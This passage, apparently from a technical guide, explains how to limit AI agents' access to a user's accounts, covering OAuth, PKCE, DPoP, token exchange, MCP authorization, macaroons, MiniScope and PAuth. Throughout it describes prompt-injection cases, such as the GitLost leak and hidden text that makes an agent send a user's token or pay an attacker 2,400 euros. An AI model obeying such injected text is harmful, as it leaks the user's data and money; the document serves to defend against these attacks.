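The researchers think the flaw can't be fixed in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. They are probably right about the model, which will keep misreading some issues as instructions. But whoever writes a workflow can decide not to give it both access to private data and a way to post publicly, and software can enforce that decision. GitHub's specification of October 2026 lists leaks from private to public repositories as a threat, and by default restricts what private workflows can write to public places. It isn't clear whether this would have stopped GitLost, which began with a public issue. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides content from the agent based on who wrote it and who has vetted it. The filter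 would help against strangers' issues, but a workflow meant to answer strangers has to read their issues.

### Mara's query as a proposal

The developer of Mara's agent could apply the same design to the licences. The agent doesn't write an email. It submits three fields: the operation, the identifier of the forwarded message and the quantity Mara ordered. A program outside the agent runtime then builds the reply:

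```python
def build_query(proposal, messages, suppliers):
    if set(proposal) != {"operation", "message", "ordered"}:
        raise ValueError("wrong fields")
    if proposal["operation"] != "query_quantity":
        raise ValueError("unknown operation")
    ordered = proposal["ordered"]
    if type(ordered) is not int or not 0 <= ordered <= 100:
        raise ValueError("implausible quantity")
    original = messages[proposal["message"]]
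    return {
        "to": suppliers[original["supplier"]],
        "in_reply_to": original["id"],
        "text": f"I ordered {ordered}, but your invoice shows "
                "a different quantity. Could you check it?",
    }
```

`messages` is the server's record of the forwarded mail, and `suppliers` is Mara's list of billing addresses. The agent can't change either one, so it can't choose the recipient. Mara can paste the result into a reply, or the program can send it from her account with `gmail.send`. If an injected instruction takes over the agent, the supplier may get a mistaken question about a quantity, but it won't get another supplier's invoice or a promise to pay.

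The drawback is that the agent can only ask about quantities. Asking about a wrong tax rate would need another operation, and an unusual problem might need a sentence that isn't in any template. The developer could add a field for free text, but then an attacker could put his own words, or another supplier's prices, into a message under Mara's name, so Mara should read the whole draft of any message that uses the field before it goes out. According to GitHub's specification, manual approval creates bottlenecks. That is a serious problem for a repository with hundreds of issues, but less so for a freelancer with one wrong invoice.

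## Delegated access with OAuth tokens

A drafted query is enough to dispute the third licence, but some tasks require access to Mara's mailbox. If a supplier raises its price, she may want the agent to search her 40,000 messages for last year's invoice, which nobody forwarded to it. Delegated access lets the agent, or a service acting for it, make requests to the account provider in Mara's name within stated limits. Most large providers offer this through OAuth, by issuing the application a limited token.

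### From the login to the first API call

The usual form of OAuth for an application with its own server is the authorization-code flow. The developer of Mara's agent first registers the application with Google, tells Google which address to send users back to, and receives a client ID and a client secret. Then:

1. Mara clicks "Connect Gmail" on the developer's website. The developer's server generates a long random string called the verifier, keeps it, and computes a hash of it called the challenge. It sends her browser to Google with the client ID, the permissions it wants and the challenge. The browser sees all of these, but none of them is secret.
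2. Mara logs in on Google's page. Her password goes from the browser to Google, so neither the developer's server nor the agent sees it.
3. Google shows her the application's name and the permissions it wants, and she accepts or refuses.
4. Google sends her browser back to the developer's address with an authorization code, which works once and only for a short time. The browser and the server both see the code.
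5. The server sends the code straight to Google, along with the client secret and the verifier. Google hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge. If they match, it returns an access token and, if the developer asked for one, a refresh token. The browser sees neither.
6. The server calls the Gmail API with the access token in a header. Google checks what the token permits and returns the messages.
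7. After about an hour the access token expires. The server sends Google the refresh token and gets a new access token. Mara sees none of this and may be asleep.

The verifier and the challenge belong to an extension called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange):

challenge = BASE64URL(SHA-256(verifier))

The code passes through the browser, where a malicious extension could copy it. With PKCE the copy is useless, because the thief doesn't have the verifier and can't work it out from the challenge. PKCE also stops an attacker from inserting their own code into Mara's session, since that code belongs to a different challenge. Its protection ends at step 5 and doesn't cover the tokens that Google then issues.

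Step 2 protects the password only if Mara logs in with a browser that the agent doesn't control. An agent that operates her browser could read what she types or click "accept" for her.

### A token is still a credential

With OAuth, the agent doesn't receive the password, but it may receive a reusable token that gives it access to the account. This depends on where the developer puts the token after step 5, which the consent screen doesn't show Mara. The developer can keep the token on the server or, with less work, copy it into the agent runtime so that code the model writes can call Gmail directly.

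Suppose the access token is in the runtime and the line in white type gets the agent to send it to an attacker's server. It is a *bearer token*, meaning that it works for whoever presents it, so the attacker can read Mara's mail from his own machine until it expires. An hour is probably enough to search for contracts and bank letters. He can also request password resets at her other services and read the links as they arrive. If he gets the refresh token too, he can continue for much longer. Google also requires the client secret when he uses it, but a developer who put the refresh token in the runtime may well have put the secret there too.

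This is still much better than losing the password. The token works with the Gmail API and can't be used to change Mara's password or lock her out. She can also withdraw the application's access in her Google settings without affecting anything else that uses her account. Withdrawal is less reliable at some other providers, because a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the user withdraws access.

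The developer can avoid most of this by keeping both tokens on the server and giving the agent a tool that searches for invoices. The runtime then contains no credentials that Google would accept. The agent can still misuse the tool, and Google will receive a valid token whether or not it does. A later section covers how to store refresh tokens.

### What Gmail's permissions allow

The developer requests scopes, or named permissions, in step 1, and Google refuses any call that they don't cover. These are the ones in Google's list that matter most for an agent like Mara's:

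| Scope | What the token allows | What a manipulated agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| `gmail.labels` | Create, rename and delete labels, without seeing messages | Wreck her filing |
| `gmail.metadata` | See senders, subjects and other headers, but no text or attachments | Find out whom she deals with |
| `gmail.readonly` | Read every message and attachment, and view settings | Copy the mailbox, including reset links |
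| `gmail.send` | Send mail as Mara, without reading any | Write to anyone in her name |
| `gmail.compose` | Read and change drafts, and send mail | The same, and read unfinished drafts |
| `gmail.modify` | Read, send, relabel and move mail to the bin | Copy the mailbox, impersonate her and hide messages |
| `gmail.settings.basic` | Change filters and other basic settings | Filter the bank's warnings into the bin |

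There is also a scope for full access, which adds permanent deletion to everything `gmail.modify` allows.

The narrowest scope that lets the agent read an invoice is `gmail.readonly`, because `gmail.metadata` leaves out the attachment. No Gmail scope limits access by sender, label or date, so Mara has to give the agent access to all 40,000 messages to find one old invoice. Limiting a grant to one task usually requires another program to enforce the limit, as the next section describes.

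Scopes can also be more dangerous together than apart. A token with both `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.send` gives a manipulated agent access to private data and a way to send it out, the same combination that made GitLost possible. If the agent has to both read and send mail, the developer can get a separate token for each task and keep the tokens in programs that don't share data.

### Tokens for one service or one key

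Scopes limit what a token can do, while *audience restriction* limits which services accept it. The provider's authorization server, which issues tokens, marks each one with the service it is for, and every service rejects tokens marked for another. Suppose Mara's agent uses both her accounting service and a company that reads scanned receipts. If the receipt company is dishonest, it could try the token it receives on the accounting service, which would reject it because it is marked for the receipt company. The check doesn't stop someone who steals the accounting token from using it on the accounting service.

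DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) prevents someone from using a stolen token without the application's private key. The application creates a pair of keys and uses the private one to sign a proof when it asks for a token. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. Each request made with the token then needs a new signed proof that includes the HTTP method, the URL, the time and a hash of the token. Someone who copies the token from a log but doesn't have the private key can't make this proof, so the service rejects their requests.

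DPoP is much less useful against a manipulated agent. If the runtime makes its own proofs, it also holds the key, and an agent that can send out the token can send out the key with it. Keeping the key in a chip that won't release it stops the key from being copied, but the agent can still use the chip to sign proofs, like the intruder with forwarded SSH access in the first section. An attacker could even have the chip sign proofs with future times and use them later from his own machine. RFC 9449, the standard for DPoP, lets servers prevent this by requiring each proof to include a new random value that they issue.

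The DPoP proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a proof for the bank's payment address is valid whether the request sends 240 euros to the supplier or 2,400 euros to the attacker. To benefit from DPoP, the developer should keep the key in a program outside the runtime. That program may as well add the token too, which is how the credential proxies described in a later section work.

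The developer can't add DPoP alone because the provider has to support it. Banks are the most likely to do so. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, states that FAPI, a security profile for high-risk services, requires tokens that depend on a key in this way.

### Impersonation and delegation

When the developer's server calls Gmail, Google can tell from the token that the user is Mara and that the application is the developer's. It can't tell whether Mara pressed a button on the developer's website or the agent decided to act, because both calls use the same client ID. Other services may keep worse records. South notes that logs often don't distinguish an agent's call from the user's own, which makes it hard to tell afterwards who did what.

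*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines a protocol in which an application sends the authorization server a token it already has and gets another in return, usually one with a narrower use. The protocol supports both *impersonation*, where the new token identifies only Mara to the service, and *delegation*, where it identifies both Mara and the agent acting for her.

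Suppose Mara's accounting service supports token exchange, and she has connected the developer's application to it. When the agent needs to record an invoice, the developer's server sends this request to the accounting service:

```text
grant_type         = urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
subject_token      = (the token Mara granted to the application)
subject_token_type = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
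actor_token        = (a token that identifies the agent)
actor_token_type   = urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:jwt
audience           = api.ledger.example
scope              = invoices.create
```

The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Mara. If so, it issues a signed token, which might look like this after decoding:

```json
{
  "iss": "login.ledger.example",
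  "aud": "api.ledger.example",
  "sub": "mara",
  "client_id": "invoice-app",
  "scope": "invoices.create",
  "iat": 1790812800,
  "exp": 1790813100,
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The `sub` claim (short for "subject") identifies Mara, whose authority the token carries. The `act` claim identifies the agent using the token. `client_id` identifies the application the developer registered, which may include several agents as well as an ordinary website. The two times are 300 seconds apart, so the token lasts five minutes.

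The accounting service can now log that `invoice-agent` created an invoice for Mara. It can also set rules only for agents, such as forbidding any token with an `act` claim from changing the account number on an invoice. If the agent misbehaves, the service can block `invoice-agent` while Mara continues to use the website. The service still can't verify that she wanted this particular invoice recorded. If an injected line makes the agent enter a wrong amount, the service will record that amount and correctly attribute it to `invoice-agent`.

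If the developer leaves out the actor token, the login company Descope explains, the result is impersonation because the server has no actor to name. The new token then contains `mara` but no `act` claim. Mara's original token can also carry a `may_act` claim, which lists who may exchange it. If the claim lists only `invoice-agent`, the authorization server can refuse the exchange when another program presents Mara's token with its own actor token.

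The exchange should run on the developer's server. Mara's original token probably permits more than `invoices.create`, so an agent that performed the exchange itself would hold the broader token as well as the narrow one.

The arrangement becomes harder to check when agents pass work to other agents. If the invoice agent passes a scanned page to a second agent, the new token can name the second agent in `act` and the first in a nested `act`. But under RFC 8693, earlier actors are informational only, and services must not base access decisions on them. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) surveys about 80 sources and concludes that OAuth handles a single delegation well but has no adequate way to handle chains of delegation.

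### The OpenID Foundation's proposals and what came of them

Naming agents in tokens is the main recommendation of South's white paper, which the foundation published in October 2025. The paper found that OAuth already worked well for an agent that uses several tools inside one organization while the user is present, but had gaps where agents cross between organizations, work unattended for hours, serve several people at once or pass tasks to other agents. It also warned that users who face constant permission requests will start approving them without reading them. For unattended agents, it described approvals on a second device, which a later section covers.

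Earlier that year, South and other co-authors had proposed a fuller scheme in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. It adds two tokens to the one that identifies the user. The first identifies and describes the agent, and the second records what the user has delegated to that agent and within what limits. A service could then check the delegation itself instead of relying on the developer's description of it, as it usually has to today.

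A year after the white paper, services still have no common way to name the agent. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, writes that the existing standards include the `act` claim but no consistent rules for using it, so each company develops its own. His draft would give the three names in the example above fixed meanings. `client_id` would always mean the registered application, `sub` the person who granted the authority, and `act.sub` whoever exercises it. But the draft is one person's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, and the April 2026 version expires on 1 November.

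Many organizations are also a long way from needing such rules. Otsuka and colleagues cite another group's survey in which 21.9% of organizations treat agents as separate identities and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Because these figures are secondhand, they are only a rough guide. When several agents share a key, no one can tell from a log which of them acted, whatever the standard.

Adoption has been faster in two other areas, the rules for connecting agents to tools and the control that employers have over those connections.

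### The current rules for MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. An MCP server offers tools, such as one that searches mail, and an MCP client in the agent's software calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP's development kits, though automated builds presumably account for many of these.

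Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), last revised on 28 July 2026, makes authorization optional, but a remote server that uses it should follow the OAuth flow above. The client first calls the server without a token. The server rejects the request, returns the location of its authorization server, and should list the scopes the client needs. The client then sends the user's browser to the login page. The client must use PKCE, and must stop if the authorization server doesn't advertise support for it.

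MCP also requires audience restriction. The client has to name the MCP server the token is for, both when it requests the authorization code and when it exchanges that code for a token, and the server has to reject any token that wasn't issued for it. In practice, this depends on the authorization server putting the audience in the token. MCP uses ordinary bearer tokens, so a thief can still use a stolen token at the server it was issued for.

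Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also bans token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards the client's token to another service. Imagine that Mara's agent searches Gmail through an MCP server that another company runs. Two tokens are then involved:

- The agent's software has a token that works only at the MCP server.
- The MCP server has its own token from Google, which works at Gmail.

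The MCP server must not send the agent's token on to Google or accept a Google token from the agent. If it passed tokens along, the same token would have to work at both the MCP server and Google, and anyone who stole it from the agent could bypass the MCP server and any limits it enforces. The ban also keeps the Gmail token out of the agent runtime, as long as the company runs the server elsewhere. By Yu and colleagues' definition, the agent then has no reusable authority at Gmail, since Google won't accept its token. But anyone who steals that token can use every tool the MCP server offers, and Mara has to trust one more company with access to her mail.

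A server in this position can become a confused deputy. Suppose it uses a single client ID at Google for all its users' agents, and Mara has already approved that ID. An attacker registers his own client with the server and sends her a link that starts a login. Google may recognize her earlier approval and skip the consent screen, so the server could send the attacker a code for access to her mail. The rules therefore require the server to ask her for consent to each newly registered client before sending her to Google.

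The July revision also changes how clients identify themselves. South had criticized MCP for letting any program register automatically, which left servers with large numbers of anonymous clients. MCP now deprecates this method in favour of a description that the developer publishes at a web address. The authorization server can fetch the description to see which domain is responsible for the client. The description can't verify the identity of a program that runs on the user's own computer and receives the code at a local address, because another program there can use the same description. It also identifies the application rather than the agent, as `client_id` does in the example.

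Another change guards against a dishonest authorization server that tries to get a code or token from an honest one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, clients now have to check the issuer's name when the response includes it. MCP doesn't yet require authorization servers to include the name, but a later version is expected to.

Two of the rules can leave an agent with more authority than it needs:

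- If a token lacks a scope, the server can tell the client which one is missing, and the client asks for a new token with that scope *and* all the scopes it requested before. This saves the user from approving the old ones again, but the token tends to grow. If Mara lets the agent send one message, its later tokens may all permit sending.
- The OAuth rules don't apply to MCP servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the client directly. These should take their credentials from the environment. If the agent can run commands on the same computer, it may be able to read the key there, and the ban on passthrough won't help.

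### Grants from an employer

Mara decides which accounts to connect. In a company with 200 employees and ten tools, the same method would require 2,000 consent screens, and some people would connect a personal account by mistake. Many companies already have an identity provider, such as Okta, through which staff log in to all their tools. Cross-App Access lets the identity provider also approve connections between applications.

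Suppose one of Mara's clients wants an invoice agent for its bookkeepers:

1. A bookkeeper logs in to the agent's application through the company's identity provider, which gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application sends this statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the accounting service. The provider checks the company's policy, for example that she belongs to the finance group.
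3. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed grant that names the bookkeeper, the application, the accounting service and usually the scopes. The technical name is Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG.
4. The application takes the grant to the accounting service's authorization server, which applies its own rules and issues an access token.

The bookkeeper never sees a consent screen, because the administrator has consented for her. The accounting service still issues the token, so it can grant less access than the identity provider approved or refuse the request.

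The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has adopted this design as an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which is now stable. Its announcement lists Okta as the first identity provider and Claude and Visual Studio Code among the clients. It also lists seven companies whose servers support the extension, including Asana, Figma and Atlassian, though Atlassian describes its support as a private beta.

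The grant is less settled than the extension built on it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) is still an IETF working draft, and its May 2026 revision expires on 22 November unless it is renewed. The grant builds on a more general specification for carrying identity between organizations, on which the IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May. Companies that adopt the grant now may have to change their software later.

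The draft makes DPoP optional. It also gives the accounting service no standard way to identify the agent, which was the main request in South's white paper, though the service can identify the bookkeeper and the application. An application can include an actor token when it requests the grant, but Parecki and colleagues leave the rules for checking that token, and for putting an `act` claim in the result, to later extensions. They warn that an application might pair a valid user with an unrelated actor to claim more authority than the actor has.

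The identity provider's control also ends once the agent has a token. InfoQ (2026) reports that the provider decides who may connect to which server and with what scopes, but doesn't inspect what the agent does afterward. In an example from the draft, the grant lasts under 17 minutes and the access token lasts a full day. If a bookkeeper left the finance group in the morning, their agent could therefore still read the group's invoices that evening, unless the accounting service also revoked the token.

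Employees get their connections at first login, including to tools they may never use. This is convenient, but an instruction injected into an invoice can then make the agent act through any of those tools. An administrator can reduce the risk by enabling each tool's server only for the groups that need it, so a bookkeeper's agent has no connection to the design files.

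## Limiting a grant to one task

An OAuth scope limits which calls an agent can make, but not the details of each call. Suppose Mara's bank has a scope for transfers. A token that lets her agent pay a supplier 240 euros would also let it pay an attacker 2,400 euros, because both are transfers. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the *operator*, such as "transfer", from the *operation*, which also includes the arguments, in this case the amount and the recipient.

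The bank could add narrower scopes, such as one for transfers under 500 euros. But it would need a scope for every combination of limit and recipient. Even then, no scope could express an amount that depends on something the agent hasn't looked up yet, such as a quarter of an account balance.

### Putting the payment in the request

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let an application describe the access it wants in a structured object instead of a scope name. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *RFC 9396*, use a bank transfer as their main example. For Mara's invoice, the developer's server might send the bank this:

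```json
[{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "240.00"},
  "creditorName": "Supplier Ltd",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"}
}]
```

The rest of the OAuth flow stays the same. The bank shows Mara the amount and the recipient, she accepts, and the bank issues a token tied to this object. If an injected instruction then makes the agent request a transfer to another account, the bank refuses because the request doesn't match the object.

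The account provider has to do most of the work. The bank has to define the type and its fields, publish the types it supports, design a consent page for them and store what Mara approved. It also has to pass the approved details to its payment service, either inside the token or when the service requests them, and the payment service has to check them. The bank must reject any request with an unknown type or field, because if it ignored unknown fields, a misspelled limit would have no effect.

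Developers can still grant too much by accident. An object that lists the actions "read" and "write" and the data types "contacts" and "photos" allows both actions on both data types. An application that should only read contacts and write photos has to send two objects.

The standard leaves the details of each type to whoever designs the API. Zehavi (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* that the standard has no metadata for describing a type, so applications depend on agreements made outside the protocol. His draft would let applications look up the description. Until providers adopt something like it, a developer who supports three banks may have to learn three formats.

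The standard also doesn't limit a token to one use. In Lodderstedt and colleagues' example, the payment token lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token, so the bank needs its own rule against paying the same invoice twice. Sharma and colleagues object that the application must know every value when it asks for consent, so a task with five calls could require five consent screens. This matters little for Mara's single payment but would make longer tasks tiresome.

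### Macaroons

With Rich Authorization Requests, the developer has to ask the bank for each narrower token. A macaroon is a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons to replace web cookies, which are easy to steal and often give broad access (*Macaroons*, 2014).

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called *caveats*, and a signature. The signature uses HMAC, the keyed code that also protects webhooks. Suppose the bank has a secret key K and issues the developer's server a macaroon for transfers. The server adds two caveats before the agent uses it:

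s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "recipient = DE02100100109307118603")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount <= 240 EUR")

The bank gave the server s₀, and the server computed s₁ and s₂ itself. The server passes on the identifier, both caveats and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. When the bank receives the macaroon with a transfer request, it recalculates the chain from K and checks that the result is s₂. It then checks that the transfer meets both caveats.

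An attacker who gets this macaroon can't remove the limit of 240 euros, because he would need s₁ and can't compute it from s₂. He can add a third caveat that reads "amount <= 10,000 EUR", but the bank requires all the caveats to hold, so the lower limit still applies.

As with token exchange, the developer's server should do the narrowing, so that the agent never holds the broader original token. The narrowed copy is still a bearer token, and nothing in the chain counts payments, so a thief could use it to send the supplier 240 euros several times before it expires, unless the bank tracks earlier uses.

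The provider also has to understand the caveats. Madden (2024) shows how a macaroon can use familiar OAuth fields as caveats, including scope, audience and expiry time. If a macaroon has several expiry times, the earliest applies. But he lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons, and calls the most common software library for them quirky and not widely liked.

### Choosing permissions automatically

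Someone still has to decide which permissions a task needs. Mara is unlikely to know which Gmail scope covers attachments, and a developer can't predict every request she will make. Asking a language model to choose is convenient but unreliable. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary code to choose scopes. It starts from the provider's documentation, which lists the scopes that permit each API method. It places one scope below another in a hierarchy if the second permits everything the first does. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but permits fewer methods.

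Before acting, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make. MiniScope then solves an integer program, a problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers. Here x(s) is 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if it doesn't:

minimize the sum of cost(s) · x(s) over all scopes,

so that every planned call has at least one selected scope that permits it.

The solver weights each scope by the number of API methods it permits, then looks for the scopes that cover the plan with the smallest total. If the plan is to search Mara's mail and download an attachment, the solver would choose `gmail.readonly` over `gmail.modify`, which permits both calls but also many others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the smallest total, because one slightly broader scope may cover several calls. For 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods, scopes on more than one branch of the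 hierarchy would work.

MiniScope prompts the user for any permission she hasn't already granted. She can refuse it or allow it once, for the session, or permanently. The agent receives a session token that only MiniScope accepts. MiniScope checks each call against the granted permissions, replaces the session token with the real credential, and forwards the call.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time, according to their abstract. Commercial language models chose the smallest set of permissions in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. The comparison favours MiniScope, because its own cost function defines what counts as smallest. A more practical result is that the solver found six existing connectors with more access than they needed. In a simulation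 of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation 18–60% of the time, depending on the type of user.

The solver finds the least access needed for the plan it receives, but a manipulated agent can submit a bad plan. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains an instruction for the agent to delete the email afterwards. MiniScope correctly determines that the new plan needs permission to delete, but the user has to notice that she never asked for a deletion. If an attack changes only the arguments of a permitted call, MiniScope doesn't prompt her at all. Zhu and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks, so their system wouldn't stop the transfer of 2,400 euros.

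### When no grant is the smallest

MiniScope assumes that a sensible cost function can always pick the best set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tests whether a single smallest grant exists. Xu calls one grant smaller than another only if the other permits everything it does. A task can therefore have two minimal grants, each permitting something the other doesn't.

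Xu checked this against the permission tables for 517 Google APIs, with 23,852 methods, and for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's business services. He built tasks from related methods in the tables. On Google, 3.2% of these tasks had no single smallest grant. On Microsoft Graph, 29.8–33.3% had none, depending on the type of login. These percentages cover only tasks built from the tables, and nobody knows how often real agents encounter such tasks.

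Reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, is one of them. An agent could use either of these scopes:

| Scope | Methods permitted | Services reached | Methods that change data |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Xu identifies changes mostly from the type of web request, which presumably explains why a read-only scope includes methods counted as making changes. MiniScope's cost function would select `bigquery` because that scope permits fewer methods. A company that worried more about damaged data than leaked data would prefer the read-only scope.

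Xu also had six leading models choose from lists of grants that were all sufficient. They picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. That is far better than the models did in Zhu and colleagues' test, but choosing from a list meant that Xu's models couldn't forget a permission. In 22.1% of decisions, the model took a grant that another option equalled or beat on all four of Xu's measures of risk. He recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. An administrator could use that information, but Mara would probably find choosing between two technical scope names harder than answering the single prompt she gets now.

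### How PAuth turns a task into a permission

Sharma and colleagues propose a system, PAuth, in which the user's request itself defines what the agent may do. Each server works out for itself which calls the request implies and compares the agent's calls with them. In their main example, a user wants to pay part of a Citi credit card bill from an account at Chase:

1. The user writes, in effect, "If my Citi card balance is over 1,000 dollars, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account", and signs the text so that the agent can't change it. Both banks receive a copy.
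2. A language model on Chase's server translates the text into a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model sees the task and descriptions of the available tools but no outside data, so instructions hidden in an email can't reach it that way. If it fails to produce a valid program after two retries, the server authorizes nothing in advance.
3. Ordinary code extracts the parts of the program that determine Chase's transfer. Sharma and colleagues call the result a *slice*, and the server compiles it into rules.
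4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with an *envelope*, which contains the value, 1,200 dollars, a record of the call that produced it, and Citi's signature.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer 300 dollars and attaches the envelope.

In simplified form, Chase's slice is:

```text
let balance = Citi.getBalance(my card)
assert balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(my account, my card, balance / 4)
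```

Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides by four. The result matches the requested 300 dollars and the recipient is correct, so the transfer goes through. If the agent requests 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether she wants that transfer. A macaroon with a fixed limit couldn't express this rule, because nobody knew the amount when the user made the request.

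To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench from AgentDojo, an existing set of agent tasks and attacks. It has 100 tasks in banking, workplace chat, office work, travel and shopping, and 44 of them need at least three calls. After running each task normally, the researchers issued 634 calls that the user hadn't asked for. Some changed an amount or recipient, some used an unrelated tool, and others skipped a condition such as a spending limit. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 calls. The results were the same on AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, a separate agent system in which the servers exchanged envelopes over a network.

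### How far the perfect score generalizes

The result for the 100 tasks depends on their wording. With the original descriptions, only 71 ran without a question to the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something outside the text, so the researchers rewrote them. For example, "update my rent payment" became an instruction to set the payment to 1,200. Real users will often write vague requests like the first version. Even if the 100 tasks were a random sample of well-worded requests, a perfect score would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

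PAuth lets the agent fill in missing details before the user signs, with the added values highlighted, which gives attackers a new opening. If Mara writes "pay the attached invoice", a manipulated agent could add the attacker's account number, and PAuth would then enforce payment to that account. Mara would have to catch the change herself, and PAuth assumes that users review each task carefully. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for a broader slice than the user intended. It also argues that tests of such systems should measure wrongly refused calls and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

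The 634 blocked calls are weaker evidence than they appear. Once a server has the right slice, it compares values exactly, so it will reject a changed amount. The researchers didn't have attackers study PAuth and look for ways around it. A "blocked" call is also one where the server asked the user, so a user who clicks "yes" out of habit would let the attack through.

Much therefore depends on whether the slice is right. Sharma and colleagues argue that a translation error will almost always lead to an unnecessary question, because a wrong rule is unlikely to match an attacker's account number by chance. This argument is convincing for random errors, but less so for plausible misreadings. In one test, the user wants to refund "that 10.00 I just got from my friend", and the slice sends 10.00 to whoever sent the first incoming payment of that amount. If someone else had also sent 10.00, the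 money could go to the wrong person.

Another slice from the same task is harder to explain. The user has moved and wants the rent to go to a new landlord, but the printed slice searches for a scheduled payment that already goes to the new landlord's account. The existing payment presumably goes to the old landlord, in which case the search would find nothing. This may be a quirk of the test data, but two of the authors inspected every slice by hand and judged each one faithful to its task.

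PAuth also relies on servers to report their own data truthfully. Suppose Mara's agent copies a false account number from a forged invoice into her accounting service, and she later asks the agent to pay all recorded invoices. The accounting service signs the number it has, and her bank accepts the envelope. The signature shows that the number came from the accounting service, but not that it belongs to the supplier.

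PAuth also can't verify anything a language model produces during the task, such as a summary, the text of a reply or an amount read from a PDF, so the server always asks the user about these values. This applies to Mara's payment because the 240 euros appear in a PDF. The agent has to put the amount and account number into the task text for her to confirm. That is nearly the same as approving that one payment, which a later section covers. PAuth would help her more with a task that takes its values from several services that sign their replies.

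Those services would have to cooperate, and each would need a language model, which cost an average of 0.2 to 3.8 cents per task in the tests. Each service could also read the whole task, including parts that concern other companies. The published check doesn't count how often the agent has made a call, so the bank would presumably need its own protection against making the same transfer twice.

### Tasks with unknown steps

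Suppose Mara asks the agent why a supplier's price went up. It may need last year's invoice, then a contract mentioned in the invoice, then a file in a shared folder. Nobody can list these steps when she asks because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may discover that it needs a resource or a different tool only after seeing earlier results. The first grant therefore has to leave room for such discoveries and still limit what the agent can do next.

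Ibrahim and Li (*Overlaying Governance*, 2026) argue that OAuth tokens are poorly suited to such work because their contents can't change after a server issues them. Instead of listing the actions an agent can take, they would limit the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Each request would also have to meet conditions, such as arriving within a time limit or from a permitted network. For Mara's question, a program between the agent and her accounts could restrict the agent to her supplier documents but let it read them in any order.

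The agent could also request permissions one step at a time. Xu simulated 23,448 workflows on Google's APIs, always choosing the narrowest grant for the next step. In 98.8–99.5% of them, the agent ended up with no more access than if it had known the whole workflow from the start. But Mara gets more prompts this way, and the later ones come from an agent that has read more untrusted text.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that handles unexpected steps with fewer checks by a model. It makes a plan from the user's goal and the list of tools before the agent reads anything untrusted. Code compares each call with the plan, and a reasoning model reviews only the calls that don't fit. This seems reasonable when the unexpected step is opening another supplier document, but a model that can be wrong shouldn't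 authorize a payment. If the agent finds that Mara owes the supplier money, it should need a new grant to pay, and by then she can state the amount and the recipient.

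## Token vaults that store long-lived grants

A token vault is a service that stores users' long-lived grants and releases short-lived tokens on request. If the agent spends an evening finding out why a supplier's price went up, its first access token will expire long before it finishes, so some program has to keep Mara's refresh token. A developer who stores customers' refresh tokens in their own database has to encrypt them, renew them, delete them when customers leave and keep intruders out. A vault does this work for the developer.

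### From one login to many short-lived tokens

Auth0, a company that sells login services to developers, offers a product called Token Vault that works with more than 30 account providers. If Mara's agent used it, her search would go like this:

1. Mara connects Gmail once, by logging in on Google's page and accepting the permissions. Auth0 puts the resulting Google tokens in the vault. The developer's server gets only a token from Auth0, which shows that Mara has logged in.
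2. She asks for last year's invoice, and the agent calls a search tool.
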